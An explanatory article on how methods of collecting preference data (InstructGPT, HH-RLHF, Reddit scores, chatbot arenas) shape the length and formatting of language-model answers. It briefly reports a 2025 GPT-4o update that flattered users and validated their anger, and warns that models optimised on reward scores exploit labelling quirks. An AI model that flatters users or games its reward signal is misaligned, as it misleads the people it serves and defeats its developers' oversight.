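# How collection methods shape the style of preference datasets for language models

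## How preference data are collected and where style enters

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer people preferred. Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to continue raw text, and use preference datasets to train it to give the kind of answer people choose. Once it has been trained on instructions and preferences, it is called a post-trained model. Labellers are the people, paid or unpaid, whose choices become preference labels.

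Preference datasets usually record which answer a labeller chose but not why. A labeller who picks the longer of two answers may have wanted the extra facts or may have liked the look of a thorough reply, and the data are the same in both cases. Collection methods can therefore affect the length, layout and wording of a chatbot's answers as well as their content.

### From two answers to a trained model

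The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI produced such pairs for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstration answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The tuned model then generated answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so another labeller would have made the opposite choice for a good part of the pairs in any such dataset.

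OpenAI next trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between these numbers and the labellers' choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This quantity grows large when a rejected response outscores a chosen one.

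The whole procedure, including the next step, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a language model optimised too strongly for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method with workers from the labelling company Scale AI, had already warned that training gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. It also warned that having the same workforce judge the result is perilous, since their approval shows only that the model has fitted their judgments.

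Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF goal of a high score with a penalty of strength β for drift. The ideal language model for that goal has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r expresses the score of an answer through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between answers to one prompt, that term cancels:

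P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[p(A)/p₀(A)] − β log[p(B)/p₀(B)])

Here p(A) is the probability of answer A under the model in training, and p₀(A) is its probability under the starting model. Developers can fit this formula directly to the preference pairs, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get the most weight. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this method to supervised learning because the preference data are used to train the language model itself, whereas RLHF uses them to train a reward model that then guides the language model's training.

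RLHF and DPO both treat each answer as a whole, and neither formula has a term that separates an answer's content from its style. If bulleted lists appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, training can raise the score of lists (in RLHF) or their probability (in DPO), regardless of why the labellers preferred those responses.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how two versions of a model from Tülu 3, an open model family, answered the question of what RLHF is. One version was trained only on instructions, and the other was also trained on preferences with DPO. The instruction-only version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version gave similar information as a short introduction, a numbered list of five items with bold labels, and further lists of applications and challenges. Its answer was also much longer, even though the developers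 had used a variant of DPO that controls for length. The change is typical of what Lambert calls "chattiness", though one answer from each model is weak evidence.

### What counts as style

In the study of preference data, style means an answer's length, formatting, wording and tone, as distinct from what the answer claims. To measure style, analysts need features that a program can count. Arena, which runs a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, began with four: the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in Markdown, the plain-text code that chatbots use for layout. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which the organisation published under an earlier name, LMArena, added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment from very negative to very positive.

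Style is hard to separate from substance. A longer answer usually contains more claims, and a table may make a comparison clearer than a paragraph would. A finding that labellers prefer long answers could therefore reflect a preference for informative ones, unless the study holds the information fixed. Lambert goes further and objects to the phrase "just style", because how something is said is part of what readers value.

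### Prompts, answers and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probability distributions:

P(x, A, B, y) = P(x) · P(A, B | x) · P(y | A, B, x)

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and y is the label. The formula follows the steps of data collection in order, and style can enter at every step. Someone writes a prompt, a model or a person supplies two answers, and a labeller who sees the prompt and both answers chooses between them.

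Prompts often determine the form of the response. One sample prompt that Ouyang and colleagues give from the InstructGPT data is a request for a list of five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, so a good answer is a list regardless of who labels it. Other prompts limit length, for example to two paragraphs. In the InstructGPT data, 46% of customers' prompts were requests to generate some kind of text, 11% were for brainstorming and 4% were for a summary. A dataset built mostly from summary prompts would have shorter chosen responses and fewer lists, even if the same models wrote the answers and the same contractors ranked them.

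Where the answers come from matters at least as much. Most of the answers that OpenAI's contractors compared came from a model trained on the contractors' own demonstrations, so the contractors' writing habits had probably shaped both answers in a pair. Collecting preferences on a model's own answers is common. According to Lambert, developers try to use answers from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in their writing patterns and preference data work best for models that write like the one that produced the answers. Labellers can then choose only among the styles that model produces.

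The way answers are sampled affects how much they vary in style. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose labellers were given the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, with a setting that makes word choice more random, and its pairs differ in style, tone and whether the model refuses to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers at once and was asked for diverse values. Those answers differ in topic and content, but their style stays fairly constant, so the dataset reveals much less than PRISM about which tone labellers prefer.

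Style can enter at the last step through the labellers, their instructions and the interface. Contractors who rank answers to someone else's question have to guess what that person wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they may guess wrong. An early Anthropic interface offered eight grades of preference but no tie, so labellers had to favour one answer even when both seemed equal. Reward model training then reduced the grades to a binary choice, as Lambert notes, so a slight preference for the tidier-looking answer counted the same as a strong one. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists tone, format, length, the labeller's culture and the interface among the things that a reward model combines into one number. He also considers the effect of small interface changes poorly studied.

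### Measurable and expressed preferences

Suppose a collector gathers 10,000 pairs in which both answers are always bulleted lists. Labellers who love prose and labellers who cannot stand it will have no way to show the difference, because no pair offers prose. A measurable preference is a feature on which the paired answers differ, so that a choice between them could reveal a taste for it, and in this dataset prose against lists is not one. Now let the collector replace one list in each pair with paragraphs of the same content. The taste becomes measurable. If the labellers choose the paragraphs 70% of the time, the dataset also contains an expressed preference for prose, meaning that the feature predicts which answer they chose. A result of 50% would leave the preference measurable but, on average, unexpressed. (It could still hide two camps of equal size, one of which always picks prose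 and the other always lists.)

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result. Let the score of an answer be r = q + w·s, where s is 1 for a list and 0 for prose, w is the value that labellers place on lists, and q is everything else about the answer. The difference in scores is then

r(A) − r(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + w·[s(A) − s(B)]

When both answers are lists, or both are prose, the last bracket is zero and w drops out, so any value of w fits the data equally well. A reward model trained on such data will still assign some value to lists, but that value comes from its earlier training or from chance. When the answers differ in format, an analyst can estimate w. Arena controls for style with a regression of this type, which fits a strength for each chatbot and a weight for each style feature.

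Collecting more labels cannot reveal a preference for a kind of answer that the model hardly ever writes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but the labels will not show this if the model hardly ever writes the religious one. They sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards what the World Values Survey calls survival values, which stress economic and physical security. More randomness in word choice did not reliably increase the variety. Prompting a model to write four answers with diverse values at once raised the shares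 to 60% and 53%. These figures measure values rather than formatting, but the same limit applies to any feature that a model hardly varies.

Labellers' ratings can also differ from what they say they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compares people's survey answers about what they value in AI responses with the ratings they gave. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based proxies for the qualities in the survey, which had not asked about length or formatting. Surveying labellers about what they value is therefore a poor substitute for examining their ratings.

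### Recruited labellers, users and machines

Crowdsourced data, such as the InstructGPT rankings, are labels from paid workers or volunteers recruited for the task. User-generated data are labels that people leave while using a service for their own purposes, such as votes on Reddit, Stack Exchange or a chatbot arena, or clicks on a thumbs-up button. A thumbs-up click rates one answer without comparing it with another, but developers can still train on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to the chatbot model GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company thinks the clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, probably amplified this behaviour, though it had made several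 other changes at the same time.

In AI-labelled data, a language model picks the better answer, often using a written rubric, so a preference for lists in the labels comes from that model and any rubric it uses. Many new projects use AI labels because human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of serious human data collection at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

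Crowdsourced and user-generated data differ in where the prompts, answers and labels come from, as well as in the labeller's motive. Reddit users write the questions and answers and vote on them, whereas paid contractors rank a model's output. If chosen responses from a forum are shorter or more humorous than those from a labelling firm, the difference may therefore be unrelated to pay.

Documents from the people who collect preference data show what they intended. Counts and regressions on finished datasets show associations, though Arena cautions that hidden factors may confound its own analysis of sentiment. Randomised experiments, which assign screens or instructions to labellers at random, show causes. Training runs show how the data affect a model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, biased examples that made up less than 1% of the data were enough to introduce a significant format bias. Movva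 and colleagues point out that a model can learn any feature that correlates with the label, even if that feature didn't cause anyone's choice.

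## What the collectors' documents say about labellers, rewards and screens

Collectors who release preference data usually publish a paper or a dataset card (a page of notes that accompanies the files). Readers can learn from these whom the collectors recruited, how they rewarded the labellers and what they asked them to decide, but not what effect each of these choices had.

| Dataset | Labellers | What they gained | Who or what wrote the answers | What the screen showed | Question or task |
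|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons (OpenAI, 2021) | Freelance contractors | Pay | GPT-3 models that could search the web | A question and two answers with quoted sources | Which answer is more useful overall |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | About 40 screened contractors | Pay | Mostly a model trained on the contractors' demonstrations | Each answer alone, then all four to nine together | Rate each answer, then rank them all |
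| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Pay, by the task or by the hour | Anthropic's own models | The labeller's own conversation and two replies | Which reply is more helpful and honest (or, in one part, more harmful) |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | No pay; points on a leaderboard | Other volunteers | A conversation and several replies | Rank the replies |
| Stanford Human Preferences (2023) | Reddit users | No pay | Reddit users | A discussion with public scores | None; users vote comments up or down |
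| Stack Exchange votes | Users of the site | No pay | Users of the site | A question and its answers with public scores | Vote an answer up or down for usefulness |
| PRISM (2024) | Recruited participants in many countries | Pay | 21 models | The labeller's own conversation and up to four unnamed models' answers | Rate each answer on a sliding scale |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Recruited participants in five countries | Pay | One model, four answers at once | The labeller's own conversation and four answers | Choose the preferred answer |
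| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA, 2025) | Labelling companies' workers | Pay | Various language models | A prompt and two answers | Say which answer is better and by how much |
| Chatbot Arena, now Arena (since 2023) | Visitors to the website | Free use of chatbots | Two unnamed models | The visitor's own prompt and two answers | Which answer is better, with a tie allowed |
| compar:IA (French government, since 2024) | Visitors to the website | Free use of chatbots | Two unnamed models | The visitor's own prompt and two answers | Which answer is better; optional reactions to single messages |

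The arenas allow a closer comparison with paid labelling than the forums do. Arena visitors are unpaid, but like the labellers of HH-RLHF and PRISM, they write their own prompts and judge models' answers, whereas forum users judge answers from people. The arenas and the paid datasets still differ in their models and years. OpenAssistant falls between the two, because its volunteers were unpaid but came to the site to build a dataset, and they wrote replies as well as ranking them.

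### Labellers selected for agreement

OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues found candidates through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, and gave them four tests:

- Candidates flagged sensitive passages in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labelled.
- They ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
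- They wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked on a scale of 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on each of the first two tests and an average score of 6 on the third, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

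A preference for a certain style could most easily have entered through the ranking test, because a candidate who kept ranking terse answers above the researchers' favourites would have scored lower and been less likely to get the job. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to the preferences of the labellers and of OpenAI's customers.

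Two checks suggest that the screened group's judgments were not especially unusual. OpenAI hired a second group from the same two suppliers without a screening test. Members of this group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% in the screened group, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened group did. The researchers also split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labellers in the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy. But neither check measured style separately, and the screened and unscreened groups, coming from the same suppliers, could have shared a liking for thorough answers that the wider public does not have.

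In the excerpts that OpenAI published, the instructions' examples of helpful behaviour include points of style: writing in clear language, not giving "overly long or rambling answers" and not repeating information from the question. For borderline cases, labellers had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which may favour a polite service tone. However, the excerpts may not match what labellers read when they produced the training labels. They come from the instructions for the final evaluations, when OpenAI told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. While labelling the training data, they had to put helpfulness first, and the instructions changed during the project.

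Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to do the same. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a second model on labels gathered without the instruction.

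Labellers worked through two stages on screen. They first rated each answer on its own on a seven-point scale and ticked yes or no to a list of possible faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or being inappropriate for a customer assistant. They then saw all the answers together and ranked them. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and dropped those ties from the training data. This order may have drawn labellers' attention to the listed faults before they compared the answers, and the published form has no box for poor layout or excessive length. OpenAI also capped answers at about 1,000 tokens, so labellers could not reward anything longer. Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions and interfaces affect labels.

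### Labellers left to their own judgment

Anthropic gave looser guidance for HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless"). In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that they did not try to define these words and mostly let labellers interpret them. They started with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they liked. They did not filter workers by agreement about which reply was better.

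Anthropic's researchers conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge replies well. If so, spot checks of writing are an easy way to find good labellers. But the method may also select people who prefer a certain style, since fluent writers may particularly like fluent answers. When the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They call this poor compared with similar projects. Careless labelling or a real difference in taste between the workers and Anthropic's staff could explain the low figure.

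Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to interpret such disagreement. In his extension model, labellers stand in for a system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. In his evidence model, they supply independent evidence about something, such as whether an answer is harmful. He places InstructGPT under the first and HH-RLHF under the second. Under the extension model, a labeller who dislikes the designers' favourite format has made a mistake, while under the evidence model the same preference could be evidence of what readers want.

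Coyne also argues that neither project kept to its model. He criticises Anthropic for discussing hard cases with its workers on Slack, which would have mixed the researchers' judgments with the workers'. This criticism is weak, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems. His complaint about vague instructions is stronger. A labeller who has to pick a helpful answer may not know whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Someone who likes short replies but thinks the company wants thorough ones could reasonably choose either kind. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why labellers so often disagree.

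The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged answers to other people's requests, since OpenAI's customers had written about 80% of the training prompts for the reward model. HH-RLHF labellers wrote their own messages, compared two replies to each and continued the conversation from the one they chose, so they at least knew what they wanted. But people may favour replies that agree with them, and in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers at all. Continuing from the chosen reply may also make style persist, because language models tend to match the style of the text so far. In a typical conversation, which contained about four comparisons, a labeller who picked a bulleted list at the first turn might see more lists at the second.

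Anthropic told labellers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest replies, but did not expect them to check many facts. The labellers often preferred replies containing links that did not work. Links make a reply look well sourced, and labellers who do not click on them can judge the sourcing only by that appearance.

In one part of Anthropic's project, labellers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful reply, so the features of the replies they picked are not ones that anyone wanted in an assistant. Anthropic also left comparisons out of the dataset if labellers gave them the weakest grade of preference. This removed the choices most likely to rest on a trivial difference.

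The third detail is a feedback loop. Anthropic collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with an early model. For the next 52,000, the system usually generated 16 candidate replies and used a reward model trained on the first batch to pick the best. A final 22,000 came from conversations with models that Anthropic had trained by RLHF and updated roughly every week. Later labellers therefore chose among replies that earlier labels had helped to select. If the first labellers favoured long replies, later pairs would tend to have long replies on both sides, and a preference for short ones would be harder to measure.

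Pay varied within the dataset too. Mechanical Turk workers, who produced about 80% of it, were paid by the task, while Upwork workers could be paid by the hour. Bai and colleagues found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations, though Mechanical Turk produced data much faster. When workers pointed out that the system with 16 candidates was slow to reply, Anthropic raised their pay. The researchers did not compare the styles the two groups preferred.

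### Reddit scores and posting times

Nobody asked the labellers of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) to compare two answers. Reddit users vote individual comments up or down, and a comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Researchers at Stanford turned these scores into 385,000 preference pairs. Each pair consists of two top-level comments on the same post, and the rule for labelling them is:

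A is preferred to B if A has the higher score and A's author posted it no earlier than B's author posted B.

Early comments gather more votes because more people see them. Suppose one comment appears at noon and ends with a score of 50, and another appears at six in the evening and ends with 30. The noon comment may have scored higher only because of its six-hour head start, so the researchers discard the pair. If the scores are reversed, the evening comment has scored higher despite appearing later, so the researchers keep the pair, with the evening comment as the chosen response.

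The numbered criteria on the dataset card reverse this order, with the preferred comment written "no later than" the other. This is evidently a slip, because the card's explanation and its definition of the time-gap field both require the preferred comment to be the later one. A copy of the card on DagsHub, a dataset hosting site, also includes the posting times for one pair. Someone had asked a cooking forum how to take raspberries apart down to the seeds. The chosen response, which recommended an enzyme, scored 340. The other comment, about raspberry stains, was posted two seconds earlier and scored 166.

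The timing rule removes one advantage but leaves others. Reddit displays scores publicly, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score. Stanford's researchers therefore warn that their labels may differ from what users would choose if they voted independently. For example, a comment with an appealing opening line could gain a few quick votes, which would then attract more.

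The rule could also create a length effect. Long comments take longer to write, so they will often appear later than short replies to the same question. Since the chosen comment is never the earlier of the two, chosen comments could be longer on average even if voters did not care about length. Late comments may also be brief afterthoughts, which would have the opposite effect. An analyst could check this by comparing length with posting time before treating length as a voter preference.

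Stanford's other filters narrowed the range of styles. The researchers chose 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that had at least 100,000 subscribers and valued helpful answers with some objective basis. They required a score of at least 10 for each post and 2 for each comment, so even the rejected responses had some support. They excluded comments by moderators and by the person who wrote the post. They took at most 50 comments from any post to stop a few popular discussions from dominating the data.

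Four subreddits (on engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's views) supply just over half of the pairs in SHP. AskHistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources, supplies less than 1%. Its users can vote only on the answers that moderators leave up, so a preference for scholarly answers there would partly reflect the forum's rules. The researchers kept the text of hyperlinks but removed the addresses, so a count of links in SHP would miss many that voters saw.

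Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor to *SHP*, includes data from both Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Scores on Stack Exchange start at 0 instead of Reddit's 1, but early answers also get more exposure there, so posting times need the same attention. Any dataset that ranks answers by score alone will favour early ones.

### Votes between unnamed chatbots

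Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and vote without knowing which chatbots they are comparing. Hiding the names makes visitors less likely to favour a familiar brand. It also means they can judge only by the text, its layout and how fast it arrives.

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, whose first version used code from Chatbot Arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between its launch in October 2024 and 7 February 2026. About 89% of the material is in French. Visitors must tick a consent box but don't need an account. They type a prompt, read two answers side by side, continue the conversation if they like, and then vote for one model or react to individual messages. The site then reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy the answers used. Visitors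 see this too late for it to affect that vote, but it could affect their next one if they return.

Visitors receive no money, badges or rankings. Termignon and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes are spontaneous public engagement, which is only partly convincing because schools and universities use the site widely. PIX, a French platform for digital skills, has built it into a course that organisers expected more than 1.5 million students to take in 2026. Students who vote because a teacher set the exercise are unpaid, but they are not quite users who came with their own questions.

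Termignon and colleagues are unusually direct about how style may affect their data. They warn that visitors may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers, or ones with more emojis, even when the information is of similar quality. Some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may vote on length, tone or formatting instead. They list these as potential biases without estimating their size, and note that such habits are hard to separate from genuine preferences.

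Speed is another possible influence. The site waits until both answers are ready before showing them, but Termignon and colleagues think that differences in generation time may still affect attention, and that people may see faster models as more fluent or reliable. Lambert suggests that speed can also have the opposite effect, because people used to models that reason before answering may find a very quick reply less intelligent. Neither claim is based on an experiment. Speed is still worth recording, because longer answers usually take longer to generate, and an analyst who ignores speed could mistake its effect for that of length.

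Some differences in style came from the way compar:IA ran the models. Companies usually give their own models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can specify tone and format. At first, the site ran openly available models without one, so a vote against such a model may have reflected the missing instructions. The site later made its policy more consistent, but the older votes remain in the data.

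Arena visitors may also prompt models differently from ordinary chatbot users. Termignon and colleagues suggest that people come to test the models, so they ask shorter and simpler questions than when they need help. They also avoid confidential work, because the site may publish whatever they type. A preference for lively answers to test questions may not apply to long emails or legal documents. The researchers collect no information about visitors' age, education or job, so they cannot check whether particular groups strongly influence the votes.

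### What developers disclose today

The protocols from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest as accounts of how companies work. The InstructGPT and HH-RLHF papers describe OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, and are not good evidence of what the two companies ask labellers to do now. OpenAI never released the InstructGPT comparisons, but HH-RLHF, SHP and PRISM are still available to download and useful for studying what people prefer. They are less suitable for training a current model, because their answers come from people or much older models, whose writing patterns differ from those of the model being trained.

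Arena and compar:IA continue to collect votes. By February 2026, 778 users had asked for access to compar:IA's data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. In an October 2025 survey of people who had requested access, eight of the 25 respondents (32%) said they mainly used the data to train models. The licences allow anyone to analyse answers from proprietary models but prohibit training on them.

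Lambert counts NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest human-preference datasets among those recently released in connection with models. Labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference wrote justifications for their choices. These can help an analyst tell a labeller who wanted more detail from one who liked the layout, though people do not always know or report why they prefer something.

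According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released together with its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He describes human data collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Developers of the best-known models rely on professional labelling workforces, but the share of AI labels in their data is not public.

Commercial contracts help explain the secrecy, because their default terms often forbid the developer from releasing the results. The developer and the labelling company agree on long, detailed instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the company delivers data every week for six weeks. The two sides use the first weeks to refine the task, and the developer usually discards more of the early data than of the later data. Even a single purchase can therefore combine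 labels made under several versions of the instructions, and the final version would not fully describe how the data was labelled.

Developers can also collect preferences inside their own products. ChatGPT, for example, has shown some users two answers and asked which they preferred. Lambert notes that companies may train on these choices or use them only to compare models, depending on the product. Users generally cannot tell which. OpenAI described training on thumbs-up clicks only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

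Because the instructions are missing, an outsider can't tell whether labellers liked a style or the developer told them to reward it. If a new chatbot answers every question with headings and bullet points, either explanation may be right, since both could produce the same labels.

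## Length in published datasets

The chosen-longer rate is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. A rate near 50% means that length and preference are unrelated on average, and a higher rate means that the longer response was usually chosen.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the longer answer won in six datasets, counting the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF as two. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same rate for three more, as the accuracy of a rule that always guesses that the longer answer won.

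| Dataset | Basis of the labels | Mean length (tokens) | Chosen-longer rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Recruited labellers' choices | 56 | 59% | Le and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Recruited labellers' graded choices | 389 | 56% | Le and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores | 275 | 56% | Le and colleagues |
| WebGPT comparisons | Recruited labellers' choices | 169 | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
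| Stack Exchange answers | Users' upvotes | 236 | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| RLCD | The instructions given to the model that wrote the answers | 45 | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Anthropic Harmless | Recruited labellers' choices | 38 | 43% | Le and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which response is safer | 82 | 38% | Le and colleagues |
| RAIL | Several criteria for responsible AI | 47 | 34% | Le and colleagues |

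The lengths are only roughly comparable, because Le and colleagues average over chosen responses, while Singhal and colleagues average over all answers. The two groups may also have tokenized text differently.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the rates differ from 50%. Le and colleagues do not specify which part of each dataset their rates cover, but even their smallest test set has 915 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. All six rates are at least six points from 50%. Pairs of equal length lower the rate slightly, since the chosen response is not longer. This matters most for datasets of short replies, where equal lengths are more common.

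### How long the answers are and which one wins

Chosen responses in HelpSteer3-Preference are on average about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, but the chosen-longer rate is slightly lower. That rate depends only on which response in each pair is longer, so doubling the length of every response in a dataset would double the mean length without changing the rate.

Absolute length depends mostly on the prompts and on who or what wrote the answers. Anthropic's labellers chatted with early models that replied briefly, so they could not choose a 400-token reply if neither of the two offered was close to that length. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens, compared with 162 for Anthropic Helpful, and longer requests often need longer answers.

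The writers of the answers can also affect the chosen-longer rate. RLCD has the highest rate in the table, 63.1%, even though nobody compared its answers. Its creators took instructions from Anthropic's dataset and had a model produce a good and a bad answer to each, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt for the bad one. They then labelled each answer according to its prompt. The rate is high because the bad answers tended to be shorter.

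*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) built preference pairs with small, weak models and found that the chosen responses were generally shorter than the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the weak models sometimes repeated the same tokens until they hit the maximum length. If so, a low chosen-longer rate in such data would reflect this malfunction and be poor evidence that anyone prefers brevity.

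### Why shorter answers win in harmlessness data

The three harmlessness datasets all have rates below 50%, and refusals are an obvious explanation. When someone asks for help with something dangerous, "I can't help with that" is safe and short, while a response that complies may run to several steps. Singhal and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data gave somewhat lower scores to longer answers (a correlation of about −0.3). Their reward models for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD all favoured longer answers.

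In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found refusals in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF. These similar rates are weak evidence that refusals had little effect on which response won, because the counts may include earlier turns of the conversation. A refusal rate above 70% is hard to believe when nearly three-quarters of the pairs in their combined data are about helpfulness rather than harmlessness. Their average response also has about 950 characters, far more than a typical reply in this dataset, so they seem to have measured whole conversations. If they counted refusals the same way, any refusal earlier in a conversation would appear on both sides of the pair and make the two rates look alike.

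Other evidence suggests that refusals are at most a partial explanation. Chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF average 82 tokens, more than those in Anthropic Helpful, so many of them must be longer than a one-line refusal. A safe reply can also be longer than an unsafe one. In one HH-RLHF pair that Oprea and Bâra reproduce, a user says they feel better when they get drunk, and neither reply is a refusal. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness as other ways to calm down. In the shorter, rejected reply, the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying the alcohol.

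Long answers may also lose because they contain more sentences that could be harmful. A ten-sentence answer with one dangerous sentence could lose to a two-sentence answer with none, even if both are meant to help.

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's data is that labellers leaned towards the longer reply whether they were picking the more helpful reply or the more harmful one. Labellers for the harmlessness part picked the more harmful reply, so a dataset for training harmless assistants has to treat the other reply as the chosen one. If the published files do this, a chosen-longer rate of 43% means that the labellers picked the longer reply up to 57% of the time, close to the 59% in the helpfulness data. This would not obviously explain the even lower rates in PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, which come from other projects.

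An analyst could test the refusal explanation by separating the pairs in which only the chosen response refuses. Suppose these made up 30% of Anthropic Harmless, and the refusal was the longer response in 20% of them. The other pairs would then need a chosen-longer rate of about 53% to give 43% overall, so refusals would account for the whole reversal. If the other pairs had a rate well below 50%, refusals would not fully explain it.

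### Pooling opposite tendencies

Combining datasets can make a length preference look weaker than it is. Le and colleagues' training data contain 115,396 pairs from Anthropic Helpful and 42,254 from Anthropic Harmless. If the published rates apply to these pairs, the combined rate is

(115,396 × 0.59 + 42,254 × 0.43) / (115,396 + 42,254) ≈ 0.547

This 54.7% is calculated rather than published. It is close to 50% because it combines one part of the data, where the longer answer wins clearly more than half the time, with another, where it loses more than half the time. With seven Helpful pairs for every nine Harmless ones, the combined rate would be exactly 50%.

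A developer who saw only the combined figure might conclude that labellers slightly preferred longer answers, and correct for this by penalising length everywhere. The penalty would counteract the bias towards long answers in the helpfulness data but strengthen the bias towards short ones in the harmlessness data.

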